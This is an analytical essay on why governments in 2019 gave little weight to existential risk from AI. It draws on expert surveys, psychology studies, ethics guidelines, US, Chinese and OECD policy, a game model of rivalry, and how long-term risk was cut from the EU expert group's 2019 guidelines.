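Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, raised a different objection in her reply to Russell in the *New York Times* at the end of October. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to understand what people meant by a request. In her view, engineers cannot increase intelligence separately from goals and understanding. She still held this view in 2024. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*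 (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview from that year in which she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". She also thought that discussion of existential risk drew attention away from the harms of existing systems.

The usual reply is that understanding people's values is different from sharing them, as a swindler may understand his victim's wishes very well. Mitchell's point still has some force, because nobody had shown that a real machine could combine great ability with a crude, fixed goal, and the comparison with King Midas is a poor guide to AI if no machine can.

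An official following this debate in the newspapers saw distinguished scientists disagree about whether there was a problem. The 2016 survey suggests that LeCun's dismissal was a minority position, since only 30% of respondents said Russell's problem was not real or not important. Many more agreed with LeCun that researchers had better things to work on for now.

### One forecast, opposite priorities

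Even officials who accepted the experts' figures could have drawn opposite conclusions from them, depending on how far ahead they looked. Suppose, for illustration, that the machines arrive in 2061, the median date in the 2016 survey, and that there is then a 5% chance that they kill everyone. A government in 2019 can afford either safer roads, which would save 1,000 lives by 2023, or AI safety research, which would cut the 5% chance to 4.995%. Officials who looked only as far as 2023 would choose the roads, while those who also considered 2061 might choose the research.

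| Whose lives the government counts | Expected lives saved by safer roads | Expected lives saved by AI research |
|---|---|---|
| People who would otherwise die by 2023 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Everyone alive in 2061, if the population stays at 7.7 billion | 1,000 | 385,000 |
| All future people, at 10 million billion | 1,000 | 500 billion |

The last figure for future people comes from Bostrom, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that he considers it conservative. A government that stops counting in 2023 would build the safer roads, while one that counts all future people would fund the research, even if it were a million times less effective.

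The middle row is the most relevant to politics. A government only had to care about 2061, when a child born in 2019 would be 42, to prefer the research, whatever its philosophy about unborn generations. If it discounted future lives by 5% a year, the research would still be worth about 50,000 lives.

The top row is also wrong to use the median as the date. The survey gave a 10% chance by 2025. If that chance is spread evenly over nine years, the chance within a four-year term is about 4.4%, and 5% of that is roughly 1 in 450, far above the 1 in 20,000 threshold of Britain's National Risk Register. On these numbers, even a government that looked only as far as the next election had a reason to look into the matter, although research begun in 2019 might have come too late to help.

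There are good objections to calculations of this kind. The 5% was a guess about something without precedent, and nobody knew whether research would remove a thousandth of the danger or none of it. Multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes can also justify spending on almost any unlikely catastrophe. An official could reasonably refuse to base a budget on such a calculation. It was harder to justify counting the danger as zero, which is the effect of planning over a short period and considering only the median forecast date.

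### Why people neglect extinction

Psychologists and legal scholars have instead attributed people's neglect of such dangers to how they think. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied the research on cognitive bias to global risks. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an extinction. Their concern also grows far more slowly than the number of victims. Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, called the result the "tragedy of the uncommons" in 2016. He added that the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a firm from causing a disaster that would also destroy the courts.

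Schubert and colleagues tested people's moral judgments directly in a paper published in October 2019. They used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Almost everyone ranks these in that order, from best to worst, but which gap is larger depends on what matters more. The step from no deaths to 80% is larger if the deaths themselves matter more, while the step from 80% to 100% is larger if the loss of humanity's whole future does, because survivors of the lesser catastrophe could rebuild.

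Of the British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the final step, to extinction, was larger. The proportion rose to 44% when the victims were zebras and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A short reminder about the long-term consequences raised it to 50%, and the promise of a very long and happy future raised it to 77%. An American sample gave similar results, from 19% without prompting to 67% with the happy future, though the effect of sterilisation was too small to be statistically reliable. Without a prompt, then, most people think about the immediate victims and overlook the lost future.

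These experiments are limited evidence about governments. The participants were members of the public and students, and someone who sees little difference between 80% and 100% still thinks both are terrible. In another of the studies, 183 Americans on average rated reducing the risk of extinction as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as health care and education. People may say this easily when no budget is at stake, but their answers make it difficult to blame neglect on public indifference to extinction.

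The best evidence on officials comes from Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*. From late 2019 into 2020, they interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. The interviewees described institutional obstacles but no new psychological ones. They said that budgets rewarded visible results and that agencies reacted to the news cycle. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have time only for the next thing. Another interviewee thought talk of global catastrophe "scares" senior leaders and recommended the drier phrase "tail end risk mitigation".

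Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and those contacts' acquaintances, so the sample leans towards officials willing to discuss catastrophe. People are also bad at recognising their own biases. With those reservations, the interviews suggest that even a perfectly rational official in 2019 would have had little time, money or encouragement to work on a danger expected in 2061.

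### How the forecasts moved after 2019

AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey three times. The questions in 2022 and 2023 were nearly identical to the originals, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the predicted dates are reasonably comparable. The latest answers date from December 2024 but came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

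| Year of the survey | Researchers who answered | Year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The forecast date moved by two years in the first six years, so officials who had checked again in the summer of 2022 would have found little reason to change their minds. It then moved twelve years closer between two surveys about a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between them, which is the obvious explanation, although the survey had no question about why people had changed their minds.

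The forecast date still depends on how the question is worded. In the latest round, researchers gave an even chance of automating every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. Portfolio also reports that the median chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The 5% figure from 2016 answered a different question, about an "extremely bad" outcome, so it does not show that opinion was unchanged between 2016 and 2023. About a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because their employers now publish less.

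Public opinion has shifted too, as far as polls with different questions can be compared. In an online poll of 2,064 American adults for *Politico* in September 2026, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The poll also found that 48% wanted to pause AI development. It took place during a week of headlines about AI company employees who warned that AI could destroy humanity.

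## What governments did about AI in 2019, and which dangers they had in mind

By 2019, legislators and journalists were taking up AI far more often than before. Perrault and colleagues searched the US Congress's bills, committee reports and research briefings for AI keywords and found more than ten times as much activity in the Congress of 2017–2018 as in earlier years. The next Congress was on course to exceed that. American lawmakers also mentioned AI in debate more often in 2019 than in any previous year.

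In the British and Canadian parliaments, mentions of AI peaked in 2018 and fell in 2019. Brexit took up much of Westminster's time and Canada held an election in October, so the fall need not mean that members lost interest. Three separate remarks about AI by one British or Canadian member count as three mentions, while a whole debate in the American record counts as one. The figures therefore show trends within a country but can't be used to compare interest between legislatures.

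### Jobs, bias and killer robots

To measure news coverage, Perrault and colleagues used the GDELT Project, which monitors online news in 65 languages. Of the articles about AI in the two and a half years from January 2017, 17.7% also contained a word such as "jobs" or "unemployment", 2.4% contained "bias" or a variant of it, and 0.99% mentioned killer robots or autonomous weapons. They did not search for "extinction" or "superintelligence", so the share of articles containing those words is unknown. The figures also include articles that use the search terms without expressing worry, so an article about a firm with jobs to fill in its AI department counts towards the 17.7%.

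The analytics firm Quid sorted 3,661 English-language articles on AI ethics, published between August 2018 and August 2019, into themes. The largest was ethics guidelines, at 32%, followed by data privacy (14%), facial recognition (13%), and algorithmic bias and technology companies' ethics advisers (11% each). Bias was a minor subject in AI news as a whole, where work came up about seven times as often as bias.

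None of Quid's themes was extinction, but the method could easily have missed it. The sample included only articles that contained both an AI term and a word from a list drawn from sets of ethics principles, such as "fairness", "privacy" or "human control", so an article about superintelligence that used none of the listed words would have been left out. The software then grouped articles that used similar language, and a few dozen pieces on extinction would have been too few to form a theme. The result shows that extinction was not a large part of ethics coverage, but it doesn't show that the press ignored it.

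### What the writers of guidelines meant by harm

The consulting firm PwC collected 110 documents on AI ethics for the same AI Index and found sets of principles in 59 of them. It identified twelve recurring challenges, including fairness, safety and human control. Fairness appeared in all eleven documents from technology companies and all eight from think tanks and universities. PwC defined safety as not endangering people's bodies or minds, and took a related principle, human agency, to mean that nobody should give AI "fully autonomous power".

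A machine that resisted being switched off would violate both principles, but so would a warehouse robot that broke a worker's arm or a program that rejected loan applications without human review. The count doesn't show which of these dangers the writers had in mind.

In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), the Zurich ethicists Jobin, Ienca and Vayena coded 84 documents on AI ethics, 88% of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, in 60. Harm mostly meant discrimination, invasion of privacy or bodily injury. Some documents mentioned damage to infrastructure, the loss of human skills, or technology that moves faster than regulation, but the paper's list of harms does not include extinction.

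The list is incomplete, though. The 84 documents include the Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar principles, which call for planning against risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". The scheme's eleven broad values had no separate category for such planning. The ethicists also considered only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), and their sample contains nothing from a Chinese issuer.

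In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines and wrote that the most striking point was that none discussed a malevolent AGI or existential threats. This is wrong for his own sample, which includes the 2016 White House report, with its page on superintelligence, the Asilomar principles, and OpenAI's charter, whose stated subject is AGI. Hagendorff normally counted an issue only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, but he waived this rule for very short documents, and the Asilomar text and the charter each have fewer than 700 words. The journal version of the paper (2020) covers 22 guidelines.

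A handful of guidelines did raise long-term risk, mostly ones from organisations that already worked on it. This attention did not always last. The IEEE, an engineers' association, gave AGI and superintelligence a chapter in its 2016 draft guideline but dropped it from the 2019 edition.

Hagendorff observes that accountability, privacy and fairness, which each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines, are issues for which engineers had technical fixes or were close to having them. Problems without a ready fix were generally neglected. Hardly any guideline discussed deepfakes or election manipulation, two covered the protection of whistleblowers, and one considered the low-paid workers who label the data. This pattern explains the absence of existential risk better than his suggestion that computer scientists wrote most guidelines and "real" experts find the idea of strong AI rather absurd. In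 the survey by Grace and colleagues, most of the researchers took Russell's argument seriously.

### National strategies

Governments had more power over AI through their strategies than through ethics principles, because a strategy directs budgets and ministries. PwC used software to identify the topics in 48 strategies and reports. Academic partnership appeared in 94% of them, research and development in 48%, governance in 42%, and consumer protection and fairness in 2%, or one document. Such software will miss a passing remark about fairness, but the gap suggests that when governments decided what to fund, they left both existential risk and other dangers to the ethicists.

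In 2017 PwC forecast that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and politicians often repeated the figure. PwC also advised governments on designing their AI strategies, so it had a commercial interest in promoting AI.

Few of the people who wanted governments to consider catastrophe asked for much. In *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson (2020) listed six risks that lacked an adequate policy response, including totalitarian surveillance, out-of-control autonomous weapons, and AGI. They called concerns about AGI "not particularly pressing now", although they cited a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. They wanted policymakers to agree on a date to start thinking about AGI and on the signals that would bring the date forward. In 2016, the White House had promised to watch for such signals.

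### The United States

On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He directed federal agencies to give AI priority in their research, share data and computing power with researchers, train workers, and help set technical standards. The order provided no new money. Its aims included protecting civil liberties and privacy, building public trust, and keeping critical AI technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It did not mention AGI or any long-term risk.

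One federal document, the updated research plan of June 2019, still addressed long-term risk. It kept the 2016 passage on long-term safety, which calls for research on how to monitor and confine systems that improve themselves. The passage described this research as worthwhile but set no budget or deadline, so an agency could comply with the plan without funding any of it.

In January 2020 the White House budget office published draft guidance for agencies that were considering rules on AI in the private sector. Its ten principles included public participation, fairness, transparency, and safety and security. Agencies were to consider how a rule would affect innovation and growth before writing it. The budget office warned against a precautionary approach that held AI to "such an impossibly high standard that society cannot enjoy their benefits". The final version, published in November 2020,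 applied only to narrow AI and explicitly excluded general AI.

This guidance made it harder to regulate bias, and harder still to regulate AGI. An agency worried about biased lending could use past cases to show the costs and benefits of regulation, but nobody could do this for AGI because it did not exist. A cost-benefit test that looks neutral therefore makes it harder to regulate dangers that have no track record.

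The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence might have taken a longer view. Congress created it in August 2018 to advise on how AI affected American security and competitiveness. Its 15 members elected Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chairman. The other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, who directed research at Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who had recommended extensive testing to the White House in 2016 and had since moved to Google.

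Critics said that Schmidt had a conflict of interest. He was a large shareholder in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which sold cloud and AI services, and he was still its technical adviser when the commission began to recommend more government spending on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, sued the commission in September 2019 for working in secret. In December, a judge ruled that the commission had to answer requests under the freedom of information law. Schmidt's defenders replied that he followed the ethics rules for such posts, and that a commission without people from industry would not have understood the technology.

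The conflict was real, but it does little to explain the neglect of existential risk. Congress had made competitiveness part of the commission's task before anyone chose Schmidt. The members also included Jason Matheny, a former director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, who had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. Even so, the commission's interim report of November 2019 was still about keeping America ahead. It was organised around research spending, military use, talent, protecting the country's technological lead, and cooperation with allies.

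### Beijing, the OECD and the G20

The clearest official reference to superintelligence in 2019 came from China. On 25 May, a group of institutions published the Beijing AI Principles. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the group included Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Under the heading "Long-term Planning", the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The Beijing text was in Hagendorff's sample, so it is another counterexample to his claim.

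The clause recommends research and "strategic designs" but no limit on what anyone may build. A nearby passage recommends matching governance to AI's stage of development so as not to hinder its proper use, which is a reason to leave AGI rules for later.

The central government's expert committee published its own eight principles on 17 June. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policy, describes them as aspirational. The last principle calls for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, so the idea reached national policy, but without the words AGI or superintelligence. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was involved with both the Beijing principles and the government's committee. He led the drafting of the Beijing principles in May, according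 to the academy's web page, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), and the member list in New America's *Translation* of the June principles shows that he sat on the committee.

The Chinese texts do not show that China's leaders feared superintelligence more than America's did. One interested drafter could have got a sentence on the subject into a short text, and the Chinese experts had other reasons to publish. At the launch of one set of principles, a speaker told China Daily that some 40 nations and international organisations had already issued guidelines and that it was crucial for China to join the conversation.

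Three days before the Beijing text appeared, the 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had adopted AI principles with six other states. They agreed that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, and be transparent, safe and accountable. Under the safety principle, systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. This could cover a catastrophe, but the OECD's recommendations to governments were about research, data, skills and cooperation. The news site TechNode (2019) called the principles bland and the Beijing text more substantial, in part because the Beijing text acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

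In June, ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan, and adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD text. China and Russia agreed to them, although neither belongs to the OECD. Rival governments could evidently accept the same document on AI, at least when it was non-binding and did not cover weapons. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group had published its own non-binding guidelines in April.

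### The United Nations

Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on inhumane weapons. These talks came closer than any other international talks to the question of how people keep control of machines. In August 2019 the negotiators agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they did not agree on a ban. The talks run by consensus, so any military power can block a treaty, and Boyd and Wilson report that Russia and the United States continued to resist a requirement for human control.

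Many states already had weapons they could lose under a ban on autonomous weapons. Perrault and colleagues cite a survey that found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. Most existing systems were defensive, and people still decided when, where and against what kind of target to use them. The proposed ban had named opponents, an existing treaty and active campaigners, but it still failed. A treaty on AGI would have had to start without any of these.

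On 24 September Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, devoted his speech at the UN General Assembly to new technology. He raised human extinction from AI as a joke, asking whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". His serious warnings were about surveillance and what he called digital authoritarianism, and he invited other countries to a technology summit in London the following year. The British press paid more attention to that morning's Supreme Court ruling that he had suspended Parliament unlawfully.

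### How rivalry worked

In 2017 China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American officials also wanted their country to lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, argued in January 2020 that the best way to counter authoritarian uses of AI was for America and its allies to stay ahead in innovation. The White House urged Europe to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models" of regulation. Hagendorff saw the fear of falling behind as an essential motive for AI development in China, the United States and Europe. He thought talk of a race made precaution less likely, whether or not the race was real.

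Both the United States and China had reason to worry about the figures. China had published more AI papers per year than the United States since 2006, but researchers cited American papers about 50% more often than Chinese ones, after adjustment for field. Perrault and colleagues thought it too simple to describe AI as a contest between two countries, since Finland, India, Singapore and Israel each led in some area. Officials in Washington largely continued to see it as one.

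A simple model shows why rivalry can discourage caution. Suppose two governments must each choose between rushing AI development and proceeding carefully. A country gets 10 points if it leads, 5 if it ties, and 0 if it falls behind. Each country that rushes adds a 10% chance of an accident that hurts both equally. These numbers are only illustrative.

| A government's choice | Expected result if its rival is careful | Expected result if its rival rushes |
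|---|---|---|
| Be careful, when an accident costs 20 | 5 | −2 |
| Rush, when an accident costs 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Be careful, when an accident costs 100 | 5 | −10 |
| Rush, when an accident costs 100 | 0 | −15 |

If an accident means a loss of 20 points, each government does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 1 point when they could have had 5. At a loss of 100 points, each does better by being careful, even when its rival rushes. The better choice switches at a loss of 50. An accident that ended humanity would be a far greater loss than that, so a government that believed in the danger would have no reason to race in this model. Rivalry therefore explains the neglect of existential risk only if governments also doubted the risk.

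Fear of the other side weakens this conclusion. Suppose that falling behind is worth −50 instead of 0, because the winner might dominate the loser. Rushing is then the better choice against a rival that rushes, unless an accident would mean a loss of more than 550. Officials who described Chinese leadership in AI as a threat to freedom were making this kind of argument, and they could have accepted that AI was considerably dangerous and still wanted to go faster. The model also assumes that the governments cannot make a binding agreement, which was true of AI in 2019, though partly by their own choice.

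The American government did impose binding rules on AI when the purpose was to restrain China. In October 2019 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to 28 Chinese organisations without a licence, because of their part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. One was the facial-recognition firm Megvii, whose co-founder Yin Qi sat on the committee that wrote China's national AI principles. In January 2020, the day before the White House warned agencies against over-regulating AI, the department began requiring licences to export certain software for analysing satellite images. A general dislike of regulation therefore cannot fully explain American policy, since officials objected much more to rules that might slow American firms at home than to rules that kept American technology from a rival.

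### Binding law on visible harms

Near-term harms from AI were widely discussed but led to little legislation. In April 2019 Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would have required large companies, and others that held data on more than a million people, to check their high-risk automated systems for bias, inaccuracy and threats to privacy. In June Clarke introduced a bill that would have required creators of deepfakes to label them. Neither bill came to a vote. Congress did act on deepfakes in that year's defence budget law, asking the intelligence agencies to report on foreign powers' use of them and offering prizes for ways to detect them.

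Cities, American states and China went further, with narrow rules.

| Where and when in 2019 | What the rule did | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, May | Banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition | Private companies and federal agencies |
| Virginia, July | Made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent | Other deepfakes |
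| Illinois, August | Required employers to tell job applicants that AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent | Whether the analysis was accurate or fair |
| Texas, September | Made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to harm a candidate or sway the result | Sexual deepfakes |
| California, October | Restricted election deepfakes, let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years | Facial recognition in other police cameras |
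| China, November | Required online services to label video and audio that AI had faked | The state's own surveillance |

Each of these rules covers a recognisable use of AI that affected people who could complain about it. San Francisco's supervisors also did not need to forecast anything to pass their ban, because the technology already existed and the ban applied only to city staff. AGI did not yet exist, so it had no recognisable uses and no affected people to complain, and regulating it would have required forecasting.

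Self-driving cars were the main exception to the shortage of binding rules. According to Perrault and colleagues, 29 American states had passed laws on them, though some mainly gave companies permission to operate. Since 2014, California had required companies to get permits for testing and to report every accident and every time the driver took over from the software. By 2018 it had licensed more than 50 companies and 500 cars. These rules were close to the licensing and incident reporting that weeatquince wanted for AI in general, and the industry grew quickly under them.

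In 2018 California recorded 46 crashes in autonomous mode over about two million miles. Roger McCarthy, an engineer who advised the AI Index, thought the true number was higher because drivers sometimes switched off the automation just before a collision, and the crash was then counted as an ordinary one. Inspectors of more advanced systems would have the same problem if the companies they inspected classified the failures themselves.

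Doug Ducey, the Arizona governor who had objected to Musk's call for early rules, had invited self-driving car companies to his state by promising light regulation. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days later.

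## How long-term risk was cut from the EU's AI guidelines, 2018 to 2021

The European Union came closer than most governments to including long-term AI risk in official guidance. In December 2018 an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published draft ethics guidelines with a passage on AGI and other distant dangers. By April 2019 most of that passage had gone. Several people who took part later described the dispute over the passage, which makes this the best-documented case of an official body raising the subject and then dropping it.

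### The group and its rules

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. The Commission chose 52 members from nearly 500 applicants, according to *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023). Some members were independent experts and others represented particular interests.

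Companies such as Google, IBM, Nokia and Airbus supplied 23 of the group's 52 members. *No red lines*, a report by the German journalists Klöver and Fanta, also counts members from trade associations, which brings industry's total to 26, half the group. The report points out that the software company SAP had three routes into the discussion: an employee, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, the member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought industry had too much weight. Another member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, counted only four philosophers in the group, according to slides that the European Parliament published.

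The group also had a member from the AI safety field, Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to create Skype. He had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Two CSER researchers advised the group, according to CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019).

The members had to adopt the guidelines by consensus and could vote only if that failed. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, thought this rule stopped any one camp from imposing its views. But in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) also explains that the group had only nine months, which she calls very short for a body of its size. A member who objected strongly to a passage could hold up the whole document, and with so little time, cutting the passage was the quickest way to finish. Members who wanted to keep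 it could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but all 52 signed.

### The passage in the December draft

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed five "critical concerns". Four were about uses of AI that already existed or were in development: identification of people without their consent, systems that pass for human, scoring of citizens by public authorities, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, "potential longer-term concerns", took up one paragraph and four footnotes, which included three examples.

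- Artificial consciousness: machines with subjective experience, which might be able to suffer.
- Artificial moral agents: machines that reach their own moral judgments and act on them, which could leave no human responsible for the result.
- AGI that improves itself without supervision: each generation could build a more powerful one, and the system might "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in.

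Only the last example is close to existential risk, and the passage does not mention extinction. In that example, the machine starts with the right values and loses them while redesigning itself, which is a different failure from the one Russell describes. A researcher who doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself could dismiss the group's example and still accept Russell's.

The group reasoned that such events might be very improbable but could do great harm, so Europe should keep them in mind and spend resources on reducing the uncertainty. A footnote weakened this argument by comparing the long-term risks to "black swans", events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability. A sceptic could therefore ask how the group knew that the probability was low. The proposal was modest, much like the clause on long-term planning in the Beijing principles five months later, and would have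 placed no limit on what anyone could build.

The group admitted above the passage that its members had not agreed on it, and invited the public to comment. It received more than 500 responses in six weeks. Smuha reports that the comments contradicted each other most clearly on AGI and artificial moral agents, and that the public was divided in much the same way as the members.

The CSER researchers were likely supporters of the long-term passage, but they used their submission to argue for other measures. In *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, Avin and Belfield recommended mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and, where feasible, monitoring of the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI. Most of these ideas came from a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might misuse AI within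 five years. Avin and Belfield also warned against the "robot apocalypse" story. Some of their measures would also be useful against AGI, but they would have given little help to a member of the expert group who wanted to defend the passage.

### How the red lines went

The guidelines lost two items that had different opponents, though accounts often combine the two removals. The first was a set of "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops, they proposed four red lines: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring like that seen in China, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI that conceals what it is.

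Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the industry members pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Pachl blamed in particular Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed Digitaleurope, whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The published draft was already weaker than a list of prohibitions. It used the heading "critical concerns", and the group warned that it might later shorten the list. The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 kept covert AI, tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as examples of concern. They also stated that some conflicts between principles have no acceptable compromise, in which case an AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged this sentence in his slides but did not think it replaced the red lines.

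The wording that the group adopted lets a company decide for itself whether its product is acceptable. Suppose a company wants to sell a city a system that scores every resident for good conduct. If the guidelines named citizen scoring as a red line, the text would rule the system out. Under the adopted wording, the company weighs the principles against each other, records its reasoning, and may well conclude that the system is acceptable.

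Industry had an obvious interest in this change, because some members sold such products or might have wanted to. The evidence that industry members brought it about comes from two people who opposed the change and lost. Pachl was also about to negotiate with Bonefeld-Dahl over the group's recommendations on law, which they were jointly responsible for drafting. Still, the two sources' accounts agree, and Bonefeld-Dahl had an opportunity to deny them.

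### How the long-term passage went

The opponents of the long-term passage were academics. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed in.

The final guidelines still have a few sentences that call for regular assessment of long-term concerns, so the journalists overstate slightly when they write that the section then disappeared completely. The main text no longer names any of these concerns, and the request to spend resources on the uncertainty is gone. A footnote records that some members saw AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as examples of such concerns, while many others considered them unrealistic. The view that they were unrealistic was harsher than the usual view among AI researchers in the 2016 survey.

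Smuha confirms much of this from the other side. She writes that no subject caused as much argument as AGI and artificial moral agents, which the members debated until the last hour of the last meeting. Most accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were among those risks. She says the dividing lines on the most controversial points "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". By her account, then, the dispute was not simply between companies that wanted the passage removed and academics who wanted it included.

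She names no individuals, so Klöver and Fanta are the only source for the threat to withdraw. They do not identify the members who told them about it, and they print no reply from Dignum or Floridi. The threat is plausible in Floridi's case because he had argued in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but "utterly implausible", and that speculation about them distracted people from the real problems of digital technology. That opinion explains his objection without a commercial motive, although Klöver and Fanta mention that he had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics, which could suggest one. A non-binding call for research also threatened no company's products.

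The other witnesses also had something at stake. Metzinger had helped write the passage. He represented Europe's universities in the group, and his slides proposed spending 12.5% of the planned AI investment on an ethics centre and a network across those universities. Smuha was defending a process she had coordinated. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about existential risk, worked with Metzinger on text the group did not adopt. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shares Metzinger's disappointment with the result, but he was not a member of the group and cannot corroborate what happened in the meetings.

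It is therefore well established that the group proposed the passage, split over it and cut most of it, and that the split was not simply between industry and the other members. The role of Dignum and Floridi is less certain, but if the report is right, the two of them had enough leverage to remove a subject that many of their colleagues were willing to mention. It was also hard for the passage's defenders to insist on it, because Metzinger himself conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely.

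### The charge of ethics washing

As soon as the guidelines came out, Metzinger criticised them in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called them a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best document in the world on the subject. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints extracts in which he calls the guidelines short-sighted and deliberately vague, and complains that they ignore long-term risks. He thought the talk of "trustworthy AI" was really about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy.

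He called this ethics washing, which he defined in his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. The charge can therefore mean either that the guidelines were a substitute for law or that they postponed it.

Smuha mainly answered the first. She pointed out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so it was unfair to blame the experts for writing them. EU law already applied to AI systems, and nobody had announced a pause in making new laws. After the consultation, the group appointed a small legal team to remove wording that blurred the difference between ethics and law, and the final text repeats that the guidelines are not meant to replace regulation. In June 2019 the same 52 people published policy recommendations urging the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns", and to consider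 compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

Some evidence supported the charge of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped its discussions on law in November 2018 because it feared the ethics guidelines would be late, and they thought this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the group had planned to finish its recommendations in May 2019 and published them on 26 June, so the interruption delayed them by about a month. A trial of the guidelines' checklist took longer. Organisations tested it until 1 December 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. Use of the checklist remained voluntary. Smuha saw the trial as a way to learn before regulating.

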